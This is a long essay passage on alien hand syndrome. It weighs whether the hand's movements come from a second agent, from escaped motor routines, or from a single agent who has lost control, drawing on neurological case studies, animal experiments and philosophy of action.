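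Most actions use both the supplementary motor area and the lateral system. Goldberg suggested that the supplementary motor area normally also holds back movements triggered by objects unless a signal reflecting the person's intentions requires them. If a stroke damages this area on one side, the lateral system is left to control the opposite hand. The hand then responds to objects much as before, but the patient's plans no longer control it.

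Experiments on monkeys support this division. Thaler, Chen and colleagues, in *Simple learned movements*, removed the medial premotor cortex from monkeys that had learned to raise an arm to get food. The animals weren't paralysed, but they performed poorly when they had to move at their own pace. They did much better when a tone cued the movement. Goldberg also cites recordings by Brinkman and Porter from the supplementary motor area of monkeys. About 7% of the cells there fired less throughout a learned arm movement, as one would expect if those cells normally hold the movement back.

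A patient known as MA responded to a spoken order somewhat as the monkeys responded to the tone. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, who compared alien hand with utilization behaviour in 2007, takes the case from a report by Kritikos and colleagues. MA gripped an examiner's fingers with his left hand and could not let go, however hard he tried, but he released them at once when the examiner ordered him to. Goldberg's account gives a reason why the outside order should work when MA's own intention does not, though a second agent might also obey an examiner.

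The evidence from surgery is less favourable to Goldberg's theory. In 1977 Laplane and colleagues described three patients whose surgeons had removed the supplementary motor area on one side to treat epilepsy. As the theory would predict, the patients made few spontaneous movements at first but could move in response to strong commands. One side of the face did not move in a spontaneous smile but moved normally when they smiled on request. But they showed no automatic grasping. If this area alone inhibited grasping by the opposite hand, removing it should have caused that hand to grasp automatically.

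Goldberg's own model could explain this discrepancy. He thought that each supplementary motor area influences the motor cortex on both sides, so if a patient loses one, the other could still partly control the affected hand through the corpus callosum. On this model, an alien hand appears when an injury destroys the area on one side and also cuts the fibres that would let the other side compensate. Laplane's patients had lost only the area, whereas strokes in the anterior cerebral artery often damage both the area and the fibres. The cortex that the surgeons removed had also been causing seizures, so it may already have lost some of its normal function.

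### The supplementary motor area as a brake

In 2000 Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert combined the two ideas. They proposed that the supplementary motor area selects actions and inhibits responses to external triggers, while a separate, higher system, similar to Norman and Shallice's supervisory system, handles goals and intentions. In their account, an alien hand results when damage on one side removes this inhibition but leaves the higher system intact.

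Two years later, Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002) explained the steps in more detail in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*. In their account, an ordinary movement starts with a goal, such as lifting a cup. The brain then works out the motor commands, using affordances (the actions an object invites) to fit the grasp to the cup's shape and position. Other objects in view also invite actions, which the current intention normally inhibits. In a patient with an alien hand, this inhibition fails, so the sight of an object is enough to set off a movement.

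A failure of inhibition explains why the alien hand is so competent. The damage affects which movements the brain releases, not its ability to carry them out. Blakemore and colleagues contrast alien hand with optic ataxia, in which patients reach clumsily for what they want because they cannot use the object's shape to guide the hand. Alien hand is roughly the reverse, a skilled movement that the patient does not want. The patient still knows their own goal and what the hand is doing, so they notice the mismatch.

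The location of the damage broadly supports the proposal. In the cases that Della Sala and his colleagues reviewed, it tended to centre on the supplementary motor area, according to his article in The Psychologist. Nachev, Wydell and colleagues (2007), in *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action*, showed that damage to the pre-supplementary motor area, just in front of the supplementary motor area, can weaken inhibition on one side only. Their patient, whose damage was on the right, had trouble cancelling movements on the left but had normal simple reaction times, and the trouble depended on whether responses were competing. The patient's supplementary motor area was intact, though, so at least some of the inhibition seems to happen just in front of where Frith and his colleagues placed it.

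Both parts of the mechanism also have some direct evidence. *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome* reports one patient whose alien hand responded unusually strongly to pictured objects and lacked the usual automatic inhibition.

Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe (2020), in *Alien limb syndrome*, restate the idea in terms of prediction. On their theory, the brain moves the body partly by predicting the outcome of an action, and it gives each prediction a precision, which sets how much weight the prediction carries. An alien limb moves, they propose, because the brain gives far too much precision to predictions about the outcomes of possible actions. They attribute this mainly to a failure to relay input from the medial regions. In the worked example, this would be like raising the cup's contribution from 0.6 to 1.0, so that the hand would grasp even with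 the inhibition still in place. Exaggerated triggers and missing inhibition lead to the same movement, so an observer can't tell which is responsible just by watching a hand grab a cup.

### Utilization behaviour

The French neurologist François Lhermitte described utilization behaviour in 1983. He placed a pair of glasses in front of a patient, who put them on. When Lhermitte put down a second pair and then a third, the patient put those on too, wearing all three at once. Each time, he used the glasses in the normal way but had no sensible reason to put them on.

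The behaviour can be much more elaborate. Lhermitte told another patient, who was visiting his apartment, that it was a museum. The man began commenting on the pictures as if they were on display. He then chose some pictures from the floor, noticed a hammer and nails, and hammered a nail into the wall to hang one.

These cases support the view that alien hand needs no second agent. Hanging a picture takes several steps in the right order, more than most alien hands manage, yet a remark and a hammer apparently triggered it. If a person's surroundings can trigger behaviour this organised, the complexity of an alien hand's movements is weak evidence that a second agent is planning them.

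However, the patient in the apartment was using his whole body and talking about what he saw. He may have believed that his host wanted the pictures hung, since patients with utilization behaviour tend to say things like "I thought you wanted me to use them". If he did, he was acting for a reason, even if he misjudged what his host wanted. His behaviour therefore doesn't clearly show how much a routine can do by itself.

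Goldberg treats utilization behaviour as the two-sided version of the same fault. He calls movement triggered by a visible object "magnetic apraxia" when it affects one side and utilization behaviour when it affects both. Damage to one medial system leaves one hand controlled by its surroundings while the other still follows the patient's plans, and damage to both leaves neither hand under internal control. This would also explain why Lhermitte's patients were listless when nothing around them prompted action, because they had lost the medial systems that start actions from within.

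Goldberg's comparison rests partly on experiments in which Moll and Kuypers trained monkeys to reach around a transparent barrier for food and then removed much of their premotor cortex. After the operation, the monkeys reached straight for the food and hit the barrier. But the operation had damaged both the medial and the lateral areas, so Goldberg could not say which loss was responsible.

In human patients, too, the division between one-sided and two-sided lesions isn't clear, because Lhermitte found utilization behaviour after damage to one frontal lobe as well as both. He placed the critical area on the underside of the lobe. In a later review, Archibald and colleagues pointed instead to its inner surface and the deep structures connected to it, which is closer to what Goldberg's account requires.

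Frith and his colleagues instead argue that utilization behaviour requires damage to the higher system that holds the patient's goals, as well as a loss of inhibition. This would explain why such patients don't complain that their actions are foreign. If a patient lost both supplementary motor areas but kept the higher system, Goldberg would expect utilization behaviour, whereas Frith would expect two alien hands. Frith's prediction seems more plausible, because the patient would still have plans that both hands could violate.

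### When one hand undoes the other's work

The account explains grasping well, but it explains less well why the left hand pulls off a stocking that the right hand has just put on. The sight or feel of the stocking may well trigger pulling. But it could also trigger putting the stocking on, and nothing about the stocking explains why the left hand makes the movement that reverses what the patient is doing. Aboitiz and colleagues note that in the frontal form of alien hand, which best fits the idea that objects trigger the movements, the affected hand usually doesn't oppose the other.

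Defenders can reasonably reply that the trigger need not be an object. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* allows for an internal stimulus as well as one from the environment. The right hand's movement could itself prompt a response from the left. This fits the observation that the alien hand in callosal cases tends to make unwanted movements when the patient deliberately uses the other one.

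The patient's own intention could also activate the opposite routine. According to Aboitiz and colleagues, Alan Parkin proposed that conflict mainly arises in one-handed tasks that offer more than one option, such as opening or closing a bottle, and in complex tasks that are not fully automatic, such as cooking. He suggested that the hemisphere controlling the intended hand normally inhibits the other hemisphere through the corpus callosum, and that when an injury blocks this inhibition, the other hemisphere joins in.

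Suppose, using the invented numbers, that deciding to put on a stocking adds 0.3 to every routine involving stockings, including taking them off. Seeing a stocking on the foot adds another 0.3 to taking it off, for a total of 0.6. In a healthy person, inhibition of 0.4 reduces this to 0.2, and she carries on dressing. Without the inhibition, the left hand starts to take the stocking off. The patient's decision to put on a stocking has helped to cause this, because without it the total would have been only 0.3 and the left hand would have stayed still.

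This also plausibly explains the repetition Akelaitis saw. Each time the stocking comes off, the patient decides again to put it on, and the same conditions return.

Frith and his colleagues extend their account to callosal injuries. As *Alien Hand, Restless Brain* explains, inhibition from the supplementary motor area can fail because the area is damaged or because its signals cannot cross to the other hemisphere. A loss of inhibition could therefore produce both the frontal and callosal forms of alien hand.

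The patient in that study, a 45-year-old man known as AM, had both kinds of trouble in one hand. He was born without a corpus callosum but developed the symptoms only after a prolonged epileptic seizure. Once, while he was walking, his right hand grabbed a corner post and held on for several minutes as he tried to turn away. The same hand pulled off his trousers while his left was putting them on, and turned the steering wheel left when he meant to go right. It also took his wallet from his back pocket and held on to it. The post is an obvious trigger, and the trousers and the steering wheel fit Parkin's idea of a task with an opposite. The wallet is harder to explain, since AM could not see it and apparently had no intention involving it, though people reach for a wallet in their pocket every day.

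Escaped routines could also explain the more varied actions of the man Tanaka and colleagues observed. Pulling up his underpants was the opposite routine, and unbuttoning his shirt was probably a response to the buttons. Copying also fits, but less well. Goldberg's model predicts that one supplementary motor area acting alone will tend to move both hands in mirror image, and monkeys with damage on one side do this. But in the model the copying depends on the corpus callosum, and after Brinkman cut it, the monkeys could again use their hands independently. In patients, copying often follows damage to the corpus callosum, so a defender of this explanation has to assume that enough fibres survive to carry the signal.

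Missing inhibition should produce too much movement, so it poorly explains why the left hand of Tanaka's patient sometimes failed to join in. It has the same problem with a patient described by Aboitiz and colleagues. The hand she was asked to move stayed still while the other made the movement. Aboitiz and colleagues suggest that attending to a hand briefly inhibits it before the brain activates it, and that her injury spared the inhibitory fibres but damaged the activating ones. That could explain her case, but it requires too much inhibition in one hand and too little in the other.

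The reply also has a more general problem. If the trigger can be an object, the other hand's movement or the patient's own intention, almost any movement will have had a trigger, and finding one afterwards proves little. Parkin's version is better because it predicts that conflict will be common in tasks with a familiar opposite and rare in tasks without one. Dressing, doors, drawers and gear levers all fit this prediction, but they are also the cases that observers would find most striking and be most likely to report.

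Nishikawa and colleagues' patients provide unexpected support for this view. They had trouble with actions they chose themselves but not with instructions, as one would expect if the injury had disrupted the medial system and left the lateral one working. Norman and Shallice's model could also explain being stuck halfway up a staircase, even though no object is prompting a hand. They meant the model to cover mental actions as well as movements, so two plans could block each other in the same way as two movements.

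The view has no comparable explanation for why the hand pointed to the correct face, since losing inhibition doesn't account for recognizing whose face it is.

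## The case for one agent who has lost control of a hand

Healthy three-year-olds behave much like a patient whose two hands point to different faces, only one of them correctly. The philosopher Tim Bayne describes the experiment in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008). Children sort cards showing coloured animals, such as red rabbits and blue dogs, into piles by colour. The experimenter then tells them to sort by animal instead. Three-year-olds typically fail to switch, yet they usually answer correctly when the experimenter asks what they ought to be doing. Nobody concludes that each child is two agents, although the patient seems to contain one agent who knows the answer and another who doesn't.

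On the third reading of alien hand, we should count each patient as one agent, as we do with these children. Conflicting behaviour doesn't add an agent, however purposeful it looks, because people who are plainly single agents often show it. The philosopher Joana Rigato discusses several examples in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It* (2019). People with kleptomania steal things they don't need, try to resist, and feel ashamed afterwards. Some have considered suicide as a way to stop themselves. Some people with Tourette syndrome can hold back their tics for hours and then release them in private. Someone who has said something cruel in a quarrel may insist that it was the anger speaking, but we still regard them as one agent.

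Even in a healthy adult, what the hand does and what the person says can briefly conflict. In an experiment that Bayne cites, people pressed one key if they saw a particular letter and another if they didn't, while other stimuli masked some of the letters. When the experimenters urged them to hurry, they tended to press the correct key for a masked letter and then apologise for a mistake they hadn't made.

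If conflict occurs within one agent as well as between two, a fight between two hands isn't enough to show that there are two agents. This objection doesn't apply to Schechter's argument, which rests on how the hemispheres exchange information. The comparison with kleptomania is imperfect, because a person with kleptomania can describe the urge to steal, whereas Mrs GP could not explain what her left hand was doing with the fish bones.

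Bayne doesn't dismiss conflict as evidence. He asks whether a person's experiences are unified, rather than how many agents there are, and concludes that disunity in behaviour is a good guide to disunity in consciousness but doesn't guarantee it. The same caution seems right for agency. Conflict between the hands is a reason to look for a second agent, but evidence that there is one has to come from elsewhere.

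### Frankfurt's test

If Mrs GP was the only agent in her body, the movement of her left hand when it took the ice cream could have been nobody's action. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a way of deciding such cases in *The Problem of Action* (1978), and Di Nucci quotes that paper at length in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*.

Frankfurt argued against the view that a movement is an action if the right mental states cause it. The right states can cause a movement by accident. Suppose a man wants to shoot someone, and wanting it makes him so nervous that his finger twitches and fires the gun. His desire caused the shot, but the shooting wasn't his action. Frankfurt proposed instead that a movement is a person's action if the person is guiding it as it occurs.

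A person can guide a movement without constantly adjusting it. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively.

Some movements are guided by something other than the person. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if some mechanism is ready to correct it when a force would push it off course. When the light fades, the pupil widens, and a mechanism regulates how far. The widening is purposive, but it is not an action, because the person does nothing.

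Mrs GP's left hand probably corrected its path as it took the ice cream from someone who was eating it, so it probably moved purposively. But she wasn't guiding it. She intervened with her right hand, as she might have grabbed a child's wrist, and that isn't guidance, just as a driver who can stop his car only by getting out and pushing against the bonnet isn't driving it. By Frankfurt's test, then, taking the ice cream was not her action.

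The patient's own judgement fits the view that she is one agent who has lost control of a hand. Mylopoulos (2022), in *The Proprietary Nature of Agentive Experience*, quotes Bayne's explanation that such patients deny having acted because an experience of something happening has replaced the usual experience of doing something. A single agent could have that experience and say that her hand had a mind of its own.

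If the person isn't guiding the hand, something else must be correcting its path, but a mechanism can do that without being an agent, as the pupil of the eye shows. Di Nucci discusses a case in which the other guide is an agent. In a thought experiment that Frankfurt devised in 1969 for a different purpose, a man called Black wants Jones to do something, which Di Nucci takes to be killing Smith. Black will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Di Nucci argues that if Black steps in, the killing isn't Jones's action, because Jones can neither prevent nor adjust what his body does. If it is anyone's action, it is Black's, just as the blow from a baton is the policeman's.

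Mrs GP's hand could be like the pupil or like Jones's body, since both move under guidance that the person does not provide. But Black, who guides Jones's body, had wants and plans before he touched Jones's brain, whereas the mechanism that guides the pupil never has any.

In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, Bayne says that the brain's unconscious systems for controlling movement are not little people who form and carry out plans of their own. One of his examples is D.F., a woman who lost much of her ability to see shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She could post a letter through a slot although she couldn't report the slot's angle. But she picked up a screwdriver by the wrong end because she couldn't recognise what it was. The system guiding her hand was good at carrying out her aims but could do little without them.

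An important difference between an alien hand and D.F.'s is that the alien hand moves when the patient has given it nothing to do. Bayne considers what we should say about a system that started acting independently in this way, and mentions Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex experimenters had removed. Several years later she could move around using sight almost like any other monkey. Bayne takes her spontaneous behaviour as some reason to think that she was conscious of what she saw. But Helen was one monkey whether or not she was conscious of it, so unprompted action may show that an animal can do more than we thought without showing that there is a second animal.

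Frankfurt's paper also offers some support to a defender of the second agent. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, quotes his view that spiders are agents, since they can be active or passive in moving their bodies. If spiders are agents, a right hemisphere doesn't need language or deliberation to be one. However, we already know where a spider begins and ends. Frankfurt's test requires us to know which mechanisms count as the person, and this is in dispute for a patient with an alien hand. The test gives a good reason to deny that Mrs GP took the ice cream, but it can't rule out that a second agent in her body took it.

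The test gives a different result for the patients with a conflict of intentions. Di Nucci considers a milder intervention in which Black only tips Jones's decision and leaves him to carry it out. He compares this to a passenger who grabs the steering wheel just long enough to make the car take an exit. When the maintenance worker set off to smoke, felt some other desire and went back to his room, he was presumably guiding his own steps. The walk back was his action, whatever produced the desire, so it is more natural to count one agent in his case.

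### Agency in degrees

Frankfurt's test separates a person's actions from their other movements. Rigato instead ranks behaviour on seven levels by how much the person contributes to it. She relies mainly on people's reports of how each kind of behaviour feels.

| Level | Examples | What produces the movement | Can the person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie-like behaviour | Anarchic hand, absent-mindedly putting down keys | A stimulus or a signal in the brain | No |
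| Alienated behaviour | Utilization behaviour, deep hypnosis | A stimulus and an intention that isn't the person's own | No |
| Reactive behaviour | Tics without warning, a nervous twitch | A stimulus with a brain signal or an emotion | No |
| Purposive behaviour | Tics after a warning urge, addiction, kleptomania, rage | An urge | With effort |
| Spontaneous action | Making breakfast | Reasons and standing intentions | Easily |
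| Action on the spot | Choosing a pair of socks | A quick decision | Easily |
| Deliberative action | Deciding whether to take a job far away | Weighing reasons, then a decision | Easily |

Rigato counts only the last three levels as actions, because only at those levels can the person change course for a reason. Someone walking to the car will turn back if they remember parking it elsewhere. The anarchic hand keeps going whatever reasons its owner has for stopping, and Rigato compares its movements to a reflex.

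Rigato puts the hand on the same level as absent-mindedness because, she says, people in both cases make coherent movements that they neither intend nor are aware of. This seems wrong for many patients. Mrs GP knew what her hand was doing and was begging it to stop embarrassing her when it went for the ice cream. An absent-minded person who notices that she is putting her keys in the fridge can stop, but noticing did not help Mrs GP stop her hand. Its behaviour looks more like a tic that comes without warning, which a person is aware of but can't prevent. That would move it up two levels, though it would still fall short of action, so Rigato's main conclusion holds.

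The levels apply to pieces of behaviour, so one patient can appear at several of them. The movement of the construction worker's left hand when it shut the sliding door belonged near the bottom of the table. He felt and could describe his wish to go back down the stairs, so it belonged at least with the urges. Following his doctor's instructions was a full action. These differences give no reason to think that the number of agents in him changed during the day.

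On a graded view, the question of whether there are one or two agents is therefore less pressing. If Mrs GP contributed almost nothing to a movement, it doesn't follow that another agent contributed the rest, since a movement such as a sneeze can happen without a second agent. But a low score doesn't exclude a second agent. Jones would score near zero for a killing that Black controlled, while Black would score near the top. To rule out a second agent in a patient, someone would have to score the movement again from the point of view of the right hemisphere, which usually can't report how anything feels. Rigato is willing to call most mammals agents because their behaviour is flexible and directed at goals. By that standard, the right hemisphere of a split-brain subject might well be an agent too.

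Agency could also come in degrees in a more radical way than a person contributing more or less to an act. Some philosophers have suggested that the number of agents need not be whole. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review of the experimental evidence, mentions the possibility of one and a half first-person perspectives. If becoming an agent depends on having enough organisation, some damaged brains could fall between one agent and two, and further experiments would not produce a whole number.

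### One agent with divided perception

Yair Pinto and his colleagues defend the one-agent view even for people with a completely severed corpus callosum, the case where it looks least likely to be true. In *Split brain* (2017), by Pinto, Neville and colleagues, the two patients whose results Schechter tries to explain also rated their confidence. Even when they were highly confident, which suggests that they had consciously seen the stimulus, it made no difference whether they responded with the left hand, with the right hand or in words.

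In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), Pinto, de Haan and Lamme propose that a split brain produces one conscious agent who experiences two streams of information but cannot combine them. An Oxford University Press summary of this work (2017) describes a single agent "in control of the entire body". De Haan and colleagues compare the experience to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

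The best evidence for this view is that performance often depends on the task and the side of the stimulus, and little on which hand responds. One of Pinto's patients was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, and much better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right, whether he answered with either hand or aloud. Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry had found something similar decades earlier with faces made from halves of two different people. Patients mostly went by the right half when they had to attach a name to the face, but mostly by the left half, with either hand, when they had to find a matching face. If each hand simply belonged to its own agent, patients should have chosen different faces with each hand.

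But unified responses don't require a single agent. Two people who play one side of a chess game together make only one series of moves. De Haan and colleagues describe what looks like similar cooperation between two agents in a split-brain patient known as Joe. Researchers flashed a digit on his left and had him guess it aloud, while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. He reached the right answer this way. But de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it.

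Two patients are also a small basis for a general claim, and Pinto planned to test more, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017). By 2020 he had co-written the review by de Haan and colleagues with Bayne, Schechter and nine other researchers. They concluded that the evidence can't yet settle whether a split-brain patient is one conscious agent or two, though some of them had earlier defended opposite answers.

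The review proposes a direct test of agency. Researchers would ask a patient to choose freely among four options and to indicate the choice by imagining something specific, such as an activity. Brain imaging would then show the choice made in each hemisphere. If the four options were equally attractive, two independent choosers would agree on only about a quarter of the trials. Unrelated choices would be strong evidence against a single agent. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because two hemispheres with a lifetime of shared experiences might well have the same preferences.

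Pinto's results also don't transfer easily to alien hand. His patients could answer questions with either hand, but that is little evidence about someone whose hand takes food she doesn't want. If anything, an alien hand is an exception to the claim that one agent controls the entire body. The review includes a possibility that fits alien hand patients better, which is that the number of agents might stay the same while the agent becomes depersonalised, meaning that she sometimes no longer feels in control of what she does. This would describe only part of what happened to Mrs GP, because she had lost control of the hand as well as the feeling of controlling it.

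### One person made of two agents

Supporters of a second agent can accept almost everything in the ordinary cases. They can agree that the child sorting cards and Mrs GP are each one person, because one person may contain more than one agent. On Schechter's account, for example, a split-brain subject is one person made up of two agents. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), each hemisphere has its own memories and intentions after the surgery. This is a reason to take the two-agent view seriously for split-brain patients, since nobody has found anything similar in a person who loses their temper.

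This reply works against anyone who infers that there is one agent because there is one person with one name and one life. It also shows why the comparison with inner conflict is weakest for split-brain subjects. We count one agent in an ordinary conflict partly because the competing desires draw on the same memories and beliefs, and the surgery may have ended much of that sharing.

For most people with an alien hand, the reply doesn't refute the one-agent view. A stroke in one medial frontal cortex doesn't give each hemisphere its own memories, and many patients with callosal strokes keep part of the connection between the hemispheres. Their hands still misbehave, but the ordinary cases show that this is compatible with one agent. Showing that these patients contain two agents would take evidence of a second set of beliefs and aims, and so far the evidence is mostly the hand's behaviour.

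### Whether lost control explains anything

A different objection, from the motor-routine view, is that saying a patient has lost control of her hand only describes her problem. The one-agent view by itself doesn't explain why the hand grips a doorknob, why the left hand is the one that undoes buttons, or why the man known as MA could let go on an examiner's order but not when he tried to by himself. Goldberg's two movement systems offer at least a partial explanation of each.

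This is largely right, but the two views are compatible, because one is about what moves the hand and the other is about how many agents there are. If a routine moved Mrs GP's hand to the ice cream, she was the only agent whose arm it could have been, even though she did not move it.

The one-agent view doesn't require the hand's movements to be simple, so it can also account for the hand that pointed to the correct face, which the routine view leaves unexplained. On the one-agent view, the patient had the information and wanted to answer the question, but damage kept the information from reaching some of the systems he used to answer. The children who could state the new rule but not sort by it were in a similar position. This explanation is only a sketch, and the details would have to come from the anatomy, but it shows how the hand's movements could be intelligent without a second intelligence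 behind them.

If simple movements, clever ones and outright opposition are all compatible with one agent, it is hard to see what a hand could do that would count against the one-agent view. Its defenders need to say in advance what would change their minds. Fair candidates would be unrelated choices in the two hemispheres, or a hand that kept pursuing an aim its owner didn't share and found new ways to reach it when the old ones failed.

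## Whether the hand pursues goals or answers to triggers

*Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* (Lunardelli, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) describes DA, a 47-year-old woman whose multiple sclerosis had damaged much of her corpus callosum. When she went to her closet for a pullover, she sometimes found that her left hand had taken a different one, even from another shelf. Her left hand also pushed doors and drawers shut while her right hand was opening them.

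DA's left hand seemed to choose its pullover by preference. If it would have gone for the same pullover wherever that pullover was, something in her wanted it, although she said she preferred another. If the hand took whichever pullover it came across, nothing in her need have wanted it. A second agent would have goals, whereas an escaped motor routine needs only a trigger. The one-agent view is compatible with either finding.

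### What a goal-directed process must do

Watching the hand isn't enough to settle this, because an escaped routine can look just as purposeful. What matters is how the movement would change if the circumstances did. A goal-directed process is one whose behaviour changes when the value of its outcome, or the means of reaching it, changes. It should do four things that a triggered routine need not do:

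- It stops when the outcome loses its value. Someone who wants coffee doesn't make a second cup after losing the taste for it.
- It changes means when the usual one fails. If the lid is stuck, the person runs it under hot water.
- It persists across interruptions. After answering the phone, the person goes back to the kitchen.
- It uses information about the situation, such as the fact that the jar is empty.

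The first two are the better tests, because a routine can also pass the last two. In Norman and Shallice's model, a routine keeps running once it has started, so it may continue after a brief interruption. It also needs some information about the situation, since a grasp has to fit the cup.

Psychologists who study habits use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test whether an animal is acting to reach a goal. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. When the rat returns, the lever delivers no pellets, so the rat can't learn from new ones that pressing has become pointless. If it presses less than a rat whose pellets kept their value, it was pressing to get the pellets. If it presses just as much, the lever alone is enough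 to prompt it.

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson showed that rats could pass this test. Adams also found that rats with much longer training kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed in one rat and habitual in another, and an observer could not tell which just by watching.

The version that uses fullness would be easy to adapt to an alien hand. Mrs GP, whose left hand took her brother's ice cream, could have eaten ice cream until she wanted no more and then sat with ice cream and another food within reach. Two agents in one body would share a stomach, so the ice cream should lose its appeal for both. If the hand still took the ice cream as often as before, it would probably be running a routine. If it switched to the other food, something that responds to value would be guiding it, but the appetite could still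 be Mrs GP's own. So the test could provide strong evidence against a second agent that wanted ice cream, but a switch to the other food wouldn't establish that there was one.

### How nearby objects affect the hand

The experiments on patients mostly tested how far the surroundings control the hand. In *Reduced endogenous control in alien hand syndrome*, Buxbaum, Giovannetti and colleagues (2005) asked a patient with an alien hand to make coffee with distracting objects nearby. They examined whether the hand's errors depended on how close a distractor was or on how closely it was related in meaning to the objects needed for the task.

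Outside factors such as an object's closeness strongly influenced the affected hand, but relevance to the task did not. The hand also repeated actions inappropriately, as someone might add sugar to a cup that already has some. The other hand made fewer errors.

The repetition is hard to reconcile with a goal, because a process that aimed at sweet coffee would stop once the coffee was sweet. The effect of closeness is weaker evidence against goals, because toddlers have goals and also grab whatever is nearest. A second agent might also have no interest in coffee, and then an object's connection with coffee wouldn't matter to it. But such an agent should sometimes reach past a nearby object for one it wanted more, and the results don't show this patient's hand doing so.

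In a second experiment, the patient made coffee while doing another task. The affected hand's repetitions and its errors prompted by the surroundings rose disproportionately, while the other hand's performance suffered significantly less. A second agent might also produce more unwanted acts while its rival was busy, but one would expect those acts to serve some purpose of its own rather than to be repetitions and distractions.

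In *Anarchic hand syndrome* (2005), Kritikos, Breen and Mattingley ran three experiments comparing MA, the man who could release an examiner's fingers when ordered to but not by trying, with one healthy person. In the first, both participants pressed a series of buttons with one hand. The cue for the next button appeared either before they began to move or only afterwards. MA's left hand, the anarchic one, was selectively impaired when he had to start moving before the cue appeared.

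In the second experiment, they moved a hand to a target on a tablet, sometimes with a distractor present. The distractor generally delayed the start of the movement, and it disrupted MA's left hand most. In the third, they moved one hand alone or both hands in mirror image. When both hands moved, MA's left hand started sooner than it did alone, and his right hand started later. The right hand's movement apparently helped the left hand start, much as an outside cue did.

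Kritikos and colleagues conclude that the affected hand relies too much on conspicuous things around it. That seems right for MA, but their experiments measured how well his left hand did what he was trying to do. Finding that a distractor slows the hand on its way to his target doesn't explain what starts it moving when he has no goal for it, which is when an alien hand is most puzzling.

Riddoch (1998), in *Visual affordances direct action*, recorded something closer to an unwanted act. A patient called ES, who had corticobasal degeneration and trouble with both hands, had to use her left hand for objects on the left and her right hand for objects on the right. According to Rounis and Humphreys (2015), in *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”*, ES tended to grasp a cup on the left with her right hand if its handle pointed right. She did this less often when the cup was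 upside down, although the handle was in the same place.

The result with the upside-down cup rules out the simplest kind of trigger. If a handle on the right were enough to set off the right hand, turning the cup over should have made no difference. The familiar look of an upright cup evidently contributed too, as we would expect if the trigger belongs to a learned routine. ES's task was to pick up the cup, not to drink from it, and the wrong hand was carrying out that task. So the goal doesn't seem to have lost its value when the cup was turned over, even though an upside-down cup is useless for drinking.

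When ES only had to point at the cups, the handle no longer had this effect, and her mistakes depended instead on uncertainty about which hand to use and where to point. The sight of the handle therefore affected which hand moved only when she was already planning to grasp something.

*Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome* describes SA, a 72-year-old woman whose alien right hand reacted to objects she saw only in pictures. She squeezed a device in her left hand when the picture showed a kitchen object and one in her right hand when it showed a tool. The direction of the object's handle was irrelevant to the task, but her right hand responded 76 milliseconds faster when the object suited a grasp by that hand, compared with an average effect of 14 milliseconds in healthy older people.

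SA could not have picked up a screwdriver shown in a picture, so it is hard to see what goal a second agent could have served by responding faster. The result therefore supports a trigger more clearly than the coffee experiment does. But the effect is much smaller than an unwanted grab. SA was still squeezing the devices as she had agreed to, and a 76-millisecond difference doesn't explain why a hand takes hold of something and keeps it.

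Triggers can also produce behaviour that looks thoughtful. Rounis and Humphreys describe an experiment in which patients with utilization behaviour were given odd instructions, such as to put the saucer on the cup. They could repeat the instruction, but they put the cup on the saucer. When told to stir a pencil with a cup, they stirred in the cup with the pencil. Few people have practised stirring with a pencil, so the patients weren't just repeating a habit. The shapes of the two objects together seem to have prompted a sensible action. Combining objects in a new and sensible-looking way is therefore not enough to show that a hand is following a plan.

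### Whether danger puts the hand off

Of these experiments, the one in *Contextual bottom-up and implicit top-down modulation of anarchic hand syndrome* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2015) came closest to changing the value of an outcome. The participant, VR, was a 47-year-old woman whose left hand had grasped almost anything put near it since surgery for two aneurysms. She kept her hands flat on a table while an examiner moved objects towards the left one. Five objects were harmless and five were dangerous, such as knives and broken glass.

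| Harmless objects (69 trials) | Dangerous objects (64 trials) |
|---|---|
| A glass | A broken glass |
| A pincushion without pins | A pincushion with pins |
| An unlit candle | A lit candle |
| Closed scissors | A knife |
| A wood file | A saw |

VR's hand stayed still for at least five seconds significantly more often when the object was dangerous. It never grasped the sharp part of the knife or the broken glass, and it moved away when the examiner brought the flame towards it. Something was adjusting the hand's behaviour to the danger, even though VR could not control the hand intentionally.

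Three of the pairs are nearly a devaluation test, because they involve the same kind of object with and without the danger. But a proper devaluation test changes only the object's value, and adding pins or a flame also changes how the object looks. The broken glass may have looked less like something to grasp. If so, the trigger was weaker and no process had to weigh the outcome.

Another part of the experiment makes this explanation more plausible. VR's hand also stayed still more often when she watched it in a mirror, although the mirror added no danger. Moro and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar view made the objects less inviting. They think the motor system may avoid danger automatically, but that emotion or attention could also have played a part. In either case, the hand can draw back from a flame without there being a second agent who fears it.

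Mark lists reports of less careful alien hands in other patients, which reached for a hot pot or scissors, or lifted a cup to the patient's mouth when the drink was too hot. A second agent would also feel the burn, so these acts are evidence against the idea that one was weighing the consequences. They are not very strong evidence, since ordinary people also burn their mouths on hot drinks.

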